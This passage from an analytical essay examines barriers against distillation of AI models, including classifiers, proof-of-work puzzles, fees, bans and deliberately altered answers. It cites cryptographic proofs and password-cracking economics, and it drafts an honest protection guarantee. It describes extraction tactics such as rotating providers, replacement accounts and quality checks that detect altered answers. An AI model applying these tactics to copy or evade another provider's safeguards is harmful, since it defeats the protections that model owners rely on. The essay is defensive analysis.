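Even so, an accurate classifier can place a heavier burden on attackers than on customers, which neither puzzles nor flat fees can do. Anthropic's reported error rate is low enough that customers could tolerate hard puzzles reserved for suspicious requests, but a provider that can recognise an attacker's requests this reliably has no reason to set a puzzle when it can refuse to answer.

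The classifier's accuracy depends on what it is meant to detect. Attempts to obtain hidden reasoning differ from most customers' requests. But a request for working code from someone who will train a student model on the final answer may look exactly like a programmer's, and Karchmer's theorem is a reason to doubt that a provider can always tell the two apart. Even with an error rate just under 0.1%, a company that sends 10,000 requests a day could have nearly ten wrongly blocked every day and be charged for them.

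### Altering the answers

A provider can follow the agencies' second recommendation and quietly give suspected distillers worse answers instead of refusing them. If the attacker doesn't notice, he wastes the training run as well as what he paid for the answers. But the NSA, CISA and FBI say that the companies they accuse run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures in the data they collect. Those checks add to the attacker's costs, but a large laboratory can presumably afford them.

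An altered answer can harm a wrongly suspected customer more than a refusal would. A customer who is refused knows something went wrong and can rephrase the question or complain, but one who gets a subtly wrong answer may act on it. The damage can be large, since the noise that weakened the copies in Wang and colleagues' test also reduced the victim model's accuracy by about a quarter.

Anthropic faced this objection in June 2026 over a safeguard with a different purpose, which silently limited Claude Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the boundary between this work and other AI research is extremely blurry, and that Anthropic's earlier safeguards had often flagged harmless requests. Anthropic then made the safeguard visible and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement quoted by the programmer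 Simon Willison. Flagged requests now go openly to a less capable model, as requests suspected of distillation already did.

The company's reason for secrecy still holds. It said in the same statement that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it. Gardner-Stephen had the same worry about spam filters.

### How far to trust the 2026 results

Nearly all the figures on how well these defences work come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies want to show customers and investors that they can protect their models, and both are asking the US government to act against distillers. Anthropic also counts only the extraction it detects, so its count would fall if some attackers switched to a method its classifiers don't recognise, even if the total amount of extraction stayed the same.

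Attackers can also switch to other providers. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the accused companies already spread their requests over several providers and switch automatically when one route closes. 许 reports that Anthropic urges other developers to adopt similar defences, because distillers could otherwise turn to less protected models and undo its efforts. With a 99% reduction at one company, the attacker might then lose only the difference in quality between that company's model and the next best.

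According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), OpenAI's stated aim is to limit distillers to less data, obtained more slowly and at a higher cost, rather than to stop them entirely. The table compares how each barrier contributes to this aim.

| Barrier | Test of deterrence it acts on | Who else bears the cost | Does a large budget defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Affordability and profitability; patience if machines are scarce | All customers, especially those with weak devices | Yes, at any difficulty customers accept |
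| Fee per answer | Affordability and profitability | All customers, in proportion to use | Yes, at any price customers accept |
| Charge for blocked requests | Affordability and profitability | Customers with wrongly blocked requests | Not if the provider blocks nearly all attempts |
| Identity checks and bans | All three, through the price and number of accounts | Customers who fail a check or lose an account | Often, through resellers and replacement accounts |
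| Legal risk | Profitability | The provider, which has to prove its case | No, but distance from US courts may |
| Withheld reasoning | Profitability and patience | Developers, and customers who supervise agents | Partly, since final answers remain on sale |
| Altered answers | Profitability | Customers under false suspicion | Partly, by paying for quality checks |

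## What guarantee a provider can state

None of these barriers makes copying impossible, so an honest provider has to say how much protection it offers, against whom and for how long. Puzzles have an advantage here because cryptographers have proved how much work it takes to solve a large number of them. But the proof is in terms of hash attempts, so a guarantee in dollars also depends on the price of hardware, and a guarantee about the model would depend on how many answers a copier needs.

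### Protection in proportion to work

Encryption protects a message with a secret key. Making the key one bit longer adds very little work for the owner but doubles the number of possible keys an attacker has to try. At 256 bits, trying them all is infeasible. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, estimates that a trillion times the computing power of Amazon Web Services, running for the age of the universe, could make about 10^45 attempts, far short of the roughly 10^77 needed to try every 256-bit value.

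Requiring ten more zero bits in a hash puzzle multiplies the work of solving it by 1,024 for attackers and customers alike. The exponential gap is between solving the puzzle and checking the solution, which keeps the provider's own work low but gives customers no advantage over an attacker who has to solve the same puzzle. On equal hardware, both must do the same amount of puzzle work, *w*, for each answer.

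Budish's paper is about Bitcoin, which has the same kind of security. Computers called miners compete to solve hash puzzles, and each winner adds a block of transactions to the public record and receives a payment. Anyone with more computing power than all the honest miners together can rewrite recent transactions, for example to take back money already spent. The argument has three steps:

1. Miners keep joining while mining is profitable, so together they spend about as much on each block as the payment for it, *P*.
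2. An attacker has to outcompute them for as long as the attack lasts, which costs some multiple *m* of *P*.
3. The attack is unprofitable only if *m* × *P* is greater than *V*, the value of a successful attack.

The network therefore has to pay miners more than *V*/*m* for every block, whether or not anyone attacks. Budish reports that Bitcoin paid about $250,000 a block in recent years, or $36 million a day. If an attack cost as much as the payments for 20 blocks (a hypothetical figure), the network would be safe only from attacks worth less than $5 million. To be safe from an attack worth 1,000 times as much, it would have to pay miners 1,000 times as much, or $36 billion a day. *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (Budish, 2018), the first version of the argument, contrasts this with a lock on a door, which adds more to the security of a house than it costs.

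A proof-of-work tax has the same weakness. Suppose customers receive 100 answers for every one the attacker collects, and their computing costs the same as his. For every dollar he spends on puzzles, they spend $100. To deter the attacker who would pay at most $5.6 million for 16.4 million answers, the puzzles have to cost him about $1.3 million in total, so they would cost the customers $131 million. Deterring the attacker who has $100 million to spend would cost them about $9.6 billion. Customers also have to keep paying for as long as the provider wants protection, even after the attacker has his copy and stops paying.

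Budish finds that attacking Bitcoin becomes roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as expensive if the attack destroys the value of the attacker's specialised mining chips, because the attacker then loses the price of the chips as well as the cost of running them. This doesn't help an AI provider, because an attacker who solves puzzles on rented processors returns them afterwards.

### What the proof covers

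It may seem obvious that solving *n* puzzles takes *n* times as much work as solving one, but this isn't true of every puzzle. Stebila, Kuppusamy and colleagues (2011), in *Stronger difficulty notions for client puzzles and denial-of-service-resistant protocols*, give several counterexamples:

- In MicroMint, a payment scheme, a coin is a pair of inputs with the same hash. Finding *n* coins takes only √*n* times as much work as finding one, so 10,000 coins cost as much as 100 separate searches.
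- In one general design, the server derives all its puzzles from a single secret. Someone who finds the secret, which takes about as much work as one puzzle, can solve the rest almost for free.
- Another puzzle requires a long calculation modulo a large number that the solver could shorten by factoring the number. If each puzzle takes 2^20 steps and the number has 500 bits, factoring takes about 2^49 steps. That is far too many for one puzzle but fewer than the 2^50 steps needed to solve 2^30 puzzles separately.

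The time-lock puzzles of Rivest and colleagues have the same type of shortcut, so a provider that reused one modulus for millions of answers would need a modulus too large to factor.

Stebila and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition of difficulty. An attacker's chance of solving *n* puzzles in time *t* must be almost the same as the chance of solving one puzzle in time *t*/*n*, until *t* is long enough to solve all of them with certainty. The attacker may request more than *n* puzzles and choose which to solve, so a type of puzzle doesn't qualify if even 1% of its cases are trivially easy.

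Hashcash does qualify. Stebila and colleagues prove that someone who makes *q* hash attempts can solve *n* puzzles of difficulty *k* with probability at most

(*q* + *n*) / (*n* × 2^*k*)

The *n* added to *q* accounts for *n* guesses that the attacker submits without hashing them first. The proof uses the *random oracle model*, which treats the hash function as a perfectly random function that people can evaluate but not analyse. No real hash function is perfectly random, so the result also relies on nobody finding a shortcut in the one the provider uses.

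For 16.4 million answers at *k* = 20, *N* × 2^*k* is about 17 trillion attempts. The formula gives an attacker who makes a tenth of that many attempts at most a 10% chance of solving all the puzzles. The true chance is far smaller, because luck averages out over millions of puzzles. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its average, the chance of finishing with at least 10% fewer attempts than average is below 1 in 160,000. The provider can therefore state with great confidence that *N* answers take about *N* × 2^*k* attempts, as long as it gives every request a fresh challenge and accepts each solution only once.

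Stebila and colleagues add that a whole protocol can resist overload only if the server does no heavy computation for a request before checking the puzzle's solution. A fixed puzzle can meet this condition, but the calibrated scheme probably can't, because it has to run up to 250 teacher models on a query before it can choose the puzzle's difficulty.

Even the mathematical part of a guarantee may need correcting. An earlier version of the same paper contained a faulty result about a related puzzle. The proof divided the attempts equally among the puzzles, but an attacker who solves one puzzle early can use the remaining attempts on another. Groza and Warinschi found the error, and Stebila and colleagues corrected it.

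### Why the guarantee stops at the answers

No theorem gives a useful minimum for the number of answers an attacker needs to copy a modern model. Copying a logistic regression with *d* features exactly normally takes at least *d* + 1 answers. But most attackers want accuracy rather than an exact copy, and the number of answers they need depends on the data and models they already have, falling to zero if they already own an equally good model.

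*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* describes one way to prove that nobody can copy a model efficiently. The proof requires a defence that reliably stops every client whose queries differ from a benign client's, and a model that is hard to learn from benign queries. The paper's main theorem shows that, under its cryptographic assumption, such a defence can't exist for some models. The second requirement failed in practice for the models tested in 2022, since 24,000 ordinary queries were enough to train a house-number classifier almost as good as the original.

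A provider can guarantee how much work it requires for each answer, but not how much a recipient can learn from the answers.

### Limiting what the defenders spend

Two lines of research include the attacker's budget explicitly in their mathematics. One studies *resource burning*, which *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) defines as the verifiable consumption of a resource. The resource can be computing, memory, bandwidth or human effort. The paper assumes that an attacker can create any number of identities but has limited resources, an assumption that also suits model extraction.

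Defenders aim to use far fewer resources than the attacker. One problem that Gupta and colleagues survey is how to keep an attacker from supplying too large a share of a network's members. If honest members join at rate *J* and the attacker uses resources at rate *T*, an early solution required the honest members to use resources at a rate of O(*J* + *T*), meaning at most a constant multiple of *J* + *T*. A later solution, which assumes that honest members join at a fairly steady rate, reduces this to O(*J* + √(*TJ*)). With *J* = 100 and *T* = 10,000, and ignoring the constants, the honest members' resource use falls from 10,100 to 1,100.

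Chakraborty, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Bankrupting DoS Attackers*, obtained a similar result for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with requests. They write that in earlier puzzle-based defences, honest clients do as much work as the attacker during an attack. Their algorithm, LINEAR, requires one more unit of work for each request than for the one before, where a unit is the work the server does to handle a request. The requirement returns to one unit whenever an estimator indicates that at least one honest request has arrived since the last reset.

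Kernel.org's administrator estimated that about 2% of requests were legitimate, or one for every 49 from bots. If the 49 bot requests come first, LINEAR requires 1 + 2 + … + 49 = 1,225 units of work from the attacker. The legitimate visitor then does 50 units, and the server does another 50 to handle all 50 requests. Together, the visitor and server do 100 units, about a twelfth of the attacker's work. With 499 bot requests for each legitimate one, they do 1,000 units and the attacker does 124,750, so the ratio falls below a hundredth.

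For *g* honest requests and an attacker who spends *B*, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the fees and server costs together are at most

O( γ^(5/2) × √(*B*(*g* + 1)) + γ³(*g* + 1) )

Here γ is at least 1 and measures how far the estimator can be wrong. If γ is a constant, the defenders' cost grows only with the square root of the attacker's spending. The paper also proves that every algorithm, even a randomized one, has some inputs on which its expected cost is at least a constant multiple of √(γ*B*(*g* + 1)) + γ(*g* + 1). LINEAR is therefore about as good as possible when the estimator is accurate. LINEAR assumes that messages arrive instantly, but a second algorithm, which raises the price by doubling, tolerates delays and has nearly the same cost if few honest requests arrive during a delay.

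An AI provider could use this method even if an attacker's requests look exactly like a customer's. The estimator doesn't have to identify which requests are honest. It needs only the number of honest requests in a period, which the provider might infer from traffic on similar days.

But the theorem limits only the defenders' computation, so the attacker can still get any number of requests answered. This makes sense for a flood, because the attacker has no use for the responses. Someone copying a model wants the responses and can collect them without outnumbering the customers. If he sends one request for every 100 of theirs, the work required per request resets long before he can push it up, and he does only one or two units of work each time.

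The square-root scaling doesn't help individual customers either. In the kernel.org example, the visitor does 50 units of work for one request, while the bots average 25 per request. The defenders' total work is low only because there are so few honest requests. So a work requirement that rises with traffic still wouldn't deter an attacker without exceeding what ordinary users can bear.

### When a rational attacker stops

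Cryptographers usually consider a system broken if any sufficiently powerful attacker can defeat it. Password systems can't meet that standard because people choose weak passwords, as Harsha explains in *Modeling Rational Adversaries*. Some researchers ask whether cracking a password would be worth the cost, rather than whether anyone could do it.

Blocki, Harsha and Zhou (2018), in *On the Economics of Offline Password Cracking*, consider an attacker who has stolen a company's file of password hashes. He hashes one likely password after another and looks for matches. Let *v* be the value of a cracked password, *h* the cost of one guess, *p*ₜ the probability that guess number *t* is correct, and λₜ₋₁ the probability that an earlier guess was correct. He continues as long as

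*v* × *p*ₜ > *h* × (1 − λₜ₋₁)

The left side is the expected gain from the next guess. The right side is its expected cost, since the attacker makes that guess only if all the earlier ones have failed. A version of the formula also accounts for each password losing value as more reach the black market.

Blocki and colleagues estimated these probabilities from data on 70 million Yahoo passwords. The frequencies closely follow Zipf's law, a pattern in which a few passwords are very common and most are rare. The researchers derived from this that if a password is worth more than about 22.5 million times the cost of a guess, a rational attacker keeps guessing until he has cracked every password that fits the pattern.

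The password manager LastPass made each guess expensive by requiring 100,000 hashes, and described cracking its algorithms as "extremely difficult, even for the strongest of computers". Blocki and colleagues estimate that one hash costs $7 × 10⁻¹⁵, based on Bitcoin mining in 2013, so one guess costs $7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A hash costs about the same on an RTX 5090 rented at $0.69 an hour in 2026. If LastPass users chose passwords as strong as Yahoo users did, the threshold is only 1.6 cents, well below the $0.70 to $1.20 that stolen Yahoo passwords sold for.

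Memory-hard functions did better in this analysis. Blocki and colleagues suggest that these functions could keep the share of cracked passwords below 22.2% without making users wait a full second to log in. An AI provider can't get the same benefit by requiring a puzzle for each answer, because a customer would have to solve one every time, while a password user logs in only occasionally.

The stopping rule itself carries over to model extraction. A rational attacker keeps buying answers as long as the next one adds more to the value of the copy than the price *p* plus the puzzle cost *w*. For example, suppose each percentage point of accuracy is worth $1,000 to an attacker who has the pictures for a CIFAR10 classifier but no cheaper source of labels. The table applies the rule with this value to the copies that Shafran and colleagues trained, with the victim's accuracy as the upper limit.

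| Answers bought | Gain in accuracy | Average value of each extra answer |
|---|---|---|
| From 5,000 to 25,000 | 12.88 points | 64 cents |
| From 25,000 to 50,000 | up to 3.45 points | up to 14 cents |

If *p* + *w* is 10 cents, the attacker buys nearly all the answers. At 30 cents he stops at about 25,000, and at $1 he buys only about 5,000 and gets a much worse copy. So a tax that doesn't prevent copying may still reduce the copy's quality. The curves for language models may be less regular, since Lambert observed that outputs from a stronger teacher sometimes make a student worse.

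Providers also lack the data for such predictions. Blocki and colleagues could measure how people choose passwords, and they had a market price for *v*. No public data set shows how much each additional answer improves a rival's language model or what the rival would pay for the improvement. Their model isn't meant to cover a government that wants one particular person's password, although Blocki and colleagues note that even a government has to weigh cost against expected benefit. A state-backed laboratory is similar because its *V* may include strategic value that has no market price.

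Later password research has tried a similar approach to calibrated proof of work. *Mechanism Design in Defense Against Offline Password Attacks* describes a method that adjusts the hashing cost to the strength of each password. Gains in this field can be modest. Bai, Blocki and Ameri report that their own mechanism reduces the share of passwords a rational attacker cracks by up to 10%.

### What each budget buys

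Dividing the attacker's budget by *w*, the proved amount of work per answer, gives the provider an upper limit on how many answers the attacker can get. At 4 cents per core-hour, a puzzle that takes 10 core-seconds costs $0.00011 to solve. The table covers only the affordability test and excludes the provider's fees.

| Spent on puzzles | Answers it can unlock | Attacks the limit would stop | Attacks it would not stop |
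|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 900,000 | Copying CIFAR10 with synthetic inputs (20 million answers); collecting as much as Moonshot and MiniMax together (16.4 million) | Copying one ability of a language model (about 5,000); copying a small classifier with realistic pictures (250 to 24,000) |
| $10,000 | 90 million | Collecting as much as Anthropic attributes to Alibaba for May to July (151 million) | All the others |
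| $1 million | 9 billion | None of these | All of these |

The first row describes a student or hobbyist, the second a small company or a university group, and the third a small part of what a leading laboratory can spend. The second row's limit is also easy to get past, because solving the puzzles for 151 million answers would cost only about $17,000.

Even the protection in the first row matters only if the answers are free or very cheap. At 26 cents each, 900,000 answers would cost $234,000, so the fees would stop someone with $100 long before the puzzles did.

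The limits also depend on rented processor cores being the cheapest way to solve the puzzles, which requires a good memory-hard function. With an ordinary hash puzzle, the attacker could rent a graphics card instead. If the provider set the difficulty using the fast program on a modern processor, an attacker with $100 could unlock about 16 million answers on an RTX 5090, nearly as many as in the running example.

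To protect a single ability, the provider would have to keep the attacker below about 5,000 answers. The computational work this requires per answer is proportional to the attacker's budget.

| Attacker's budget for puzzles | Work per answer that limits him to 5,000 | Time on an eight-core laptop |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 30 core-minutes | 3 minutes 45 seconds |
| $10,000 | 50 core-hours | 6 hours 15 minutes |
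| $1 million | 5,000 core-hours | 26 days |

### A guarantee beside a slogan

For the 10-core-second puzzle, a provider could publish a statement like this:

> From 5 December 2026 to 5 March 2027, every answer from our model requires solving a memory-hard puzzle that takes 10 core-seconds on average. The cheapest way we found to solve it on 5 December 2026 was on rented processor cores at $0.04 per core-hour. At that price, someone who spends $100 on puzzles can unlock at most about 1 million answers, and must also pay our usual fees. The limit does not depend on how many accounts the person uses or what data they already have. It does not cover answers obtained from other customers or puzzles solved with stolen computing power. We do not know how many answers it takes to copy the model, but a few thousand may be enough to copy a single ability.

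Dziedzic and colleagues write that proof of work can increase an attacker's computational effort by "up to 100x." A provider that claims "Our proof-of-work system makes our model 100 times harder to steal" leaves out both the "up to" and the reference to computational effort, along with everything else a reader would need to check the claim.

| Detail | In the guarantee | In the slogan | Why the difference matters |
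|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $100 for puzzles | Missing | A hundred times a thousandth of a cent is still only a tenth of a cent. |
| Hardware | The cheapest rented machines the provider found | Missing | Puzzles made the longer Knockoff attack on CIFAR10 take 174 times as long with the 2022 solver but only 1.003 times as long with an RTX 5090. |
| Data | Any | Missing | With realistic pictures, copying the digit classifier took 67.1 seconds instead of 58.9. |
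| Accounts | Any number | Missing | If difficulty depends on an account's history, opening new accounts makes the puzzles easier. |
| Date and expiry | 90 days from a stated test | Missing | Cheaper hardware or a faster program lowers the attacker's cost. |
| What it protects | Answers | The model | Nobody knows the minimum number of answers a copy requires. |

The guarantee can hold for any number of accounts and any data because every user faces the same difficulty. A provider with calibrated puzzles would have to base its figure on the easiest puzzles anyone can get, since an attacker can open new accounts and send ordinary-looking queries. It could publish a higher figure for attackers who use a single account and unusual inputs, but only if it stated those conditions with it.

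Long attack times can mislead in the same way as large multiples. After attackers stole password hashes from LastPass in 2022, the company told users who had followed its default settings that guessing their master password with generally available technology would take "millions of years". Goldberg called this "highly misleading" in *Not in a million years*. Goldberg was writing for 1Password, a competitor, but LastPass's claim does omit the attacker's budget, and an attacker with more money can use more machines to finish sooner.

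### Retesting the guarantee

The provider can keep its figures up to date by repeating four checks before each guarantee expires:

1. Run the fastest available solvers on the cheapest processors and graphics cards for rent, and calculate *w* from their speed and price.
2. If *w* has fallen, raise the difficulty or publish a higher number of answers for the same budget.
3. Time any harder puzzle on the slowest devices that customers use.
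4. Try to copy some of the model's abilities from its own answers, and update the warning if fewer answers are now enough.

The fourth check can only show that a certain number of answers is enough for the method the provider tried. An attacker with better data or a better training method may need fewer.

If the cost of computing halves every two years, it falls by about 8% over 90 days. $100 would then unlock 980,000 answers instead of 900,000, which is still within the model guarantee's limit of 1 million. Over six years the cost would fall to an eighth, and a hash puzzle would need three more zero bits to cost the attacker as much as before. A customer with the same laptop would then wait eight times as long. Prices can also rise, as they did for H100 rentals between October 2025 and March 2026, and the provider could then make the puzzles easier without weakening the guarantee.

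Sudden changes are harder to allow for. A better program on one thread of a newer processor solves the 2022 puzzles about 170 times as fast as the original Python solver, a far larger gain than a few months of falling prices would bring. Laurie and Clayton warned in 2004 that special-purpose chips would also force up the difficulty of email puzzles. The provider could offer a reward for any cheaper method of solving its puzzles and withdraw the guarantee as soon as somebody claims the reward.

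Official standards can lag behind what security requires. Blocki and colleagues report that the US standards agency NIST raised its minimum for one password-hashing method from 1,000 iterations in 2010 to 10,000 in 2017. They found that even ten times the new minimum, which LastPass used, was insufficient.

A mathematical assumption can also fail between tests. Gupta and colleagues describe puzzles designed so that solving them does useful calculations. The puzzles' difficulty rests on assumptions about how hard certain standard problems are. If someone refuted such an assumption by finding a faster method, a provider that had cited the assumption as proof of difficulty would have to rewrite its guarantee, even if the method saved little work in practice.
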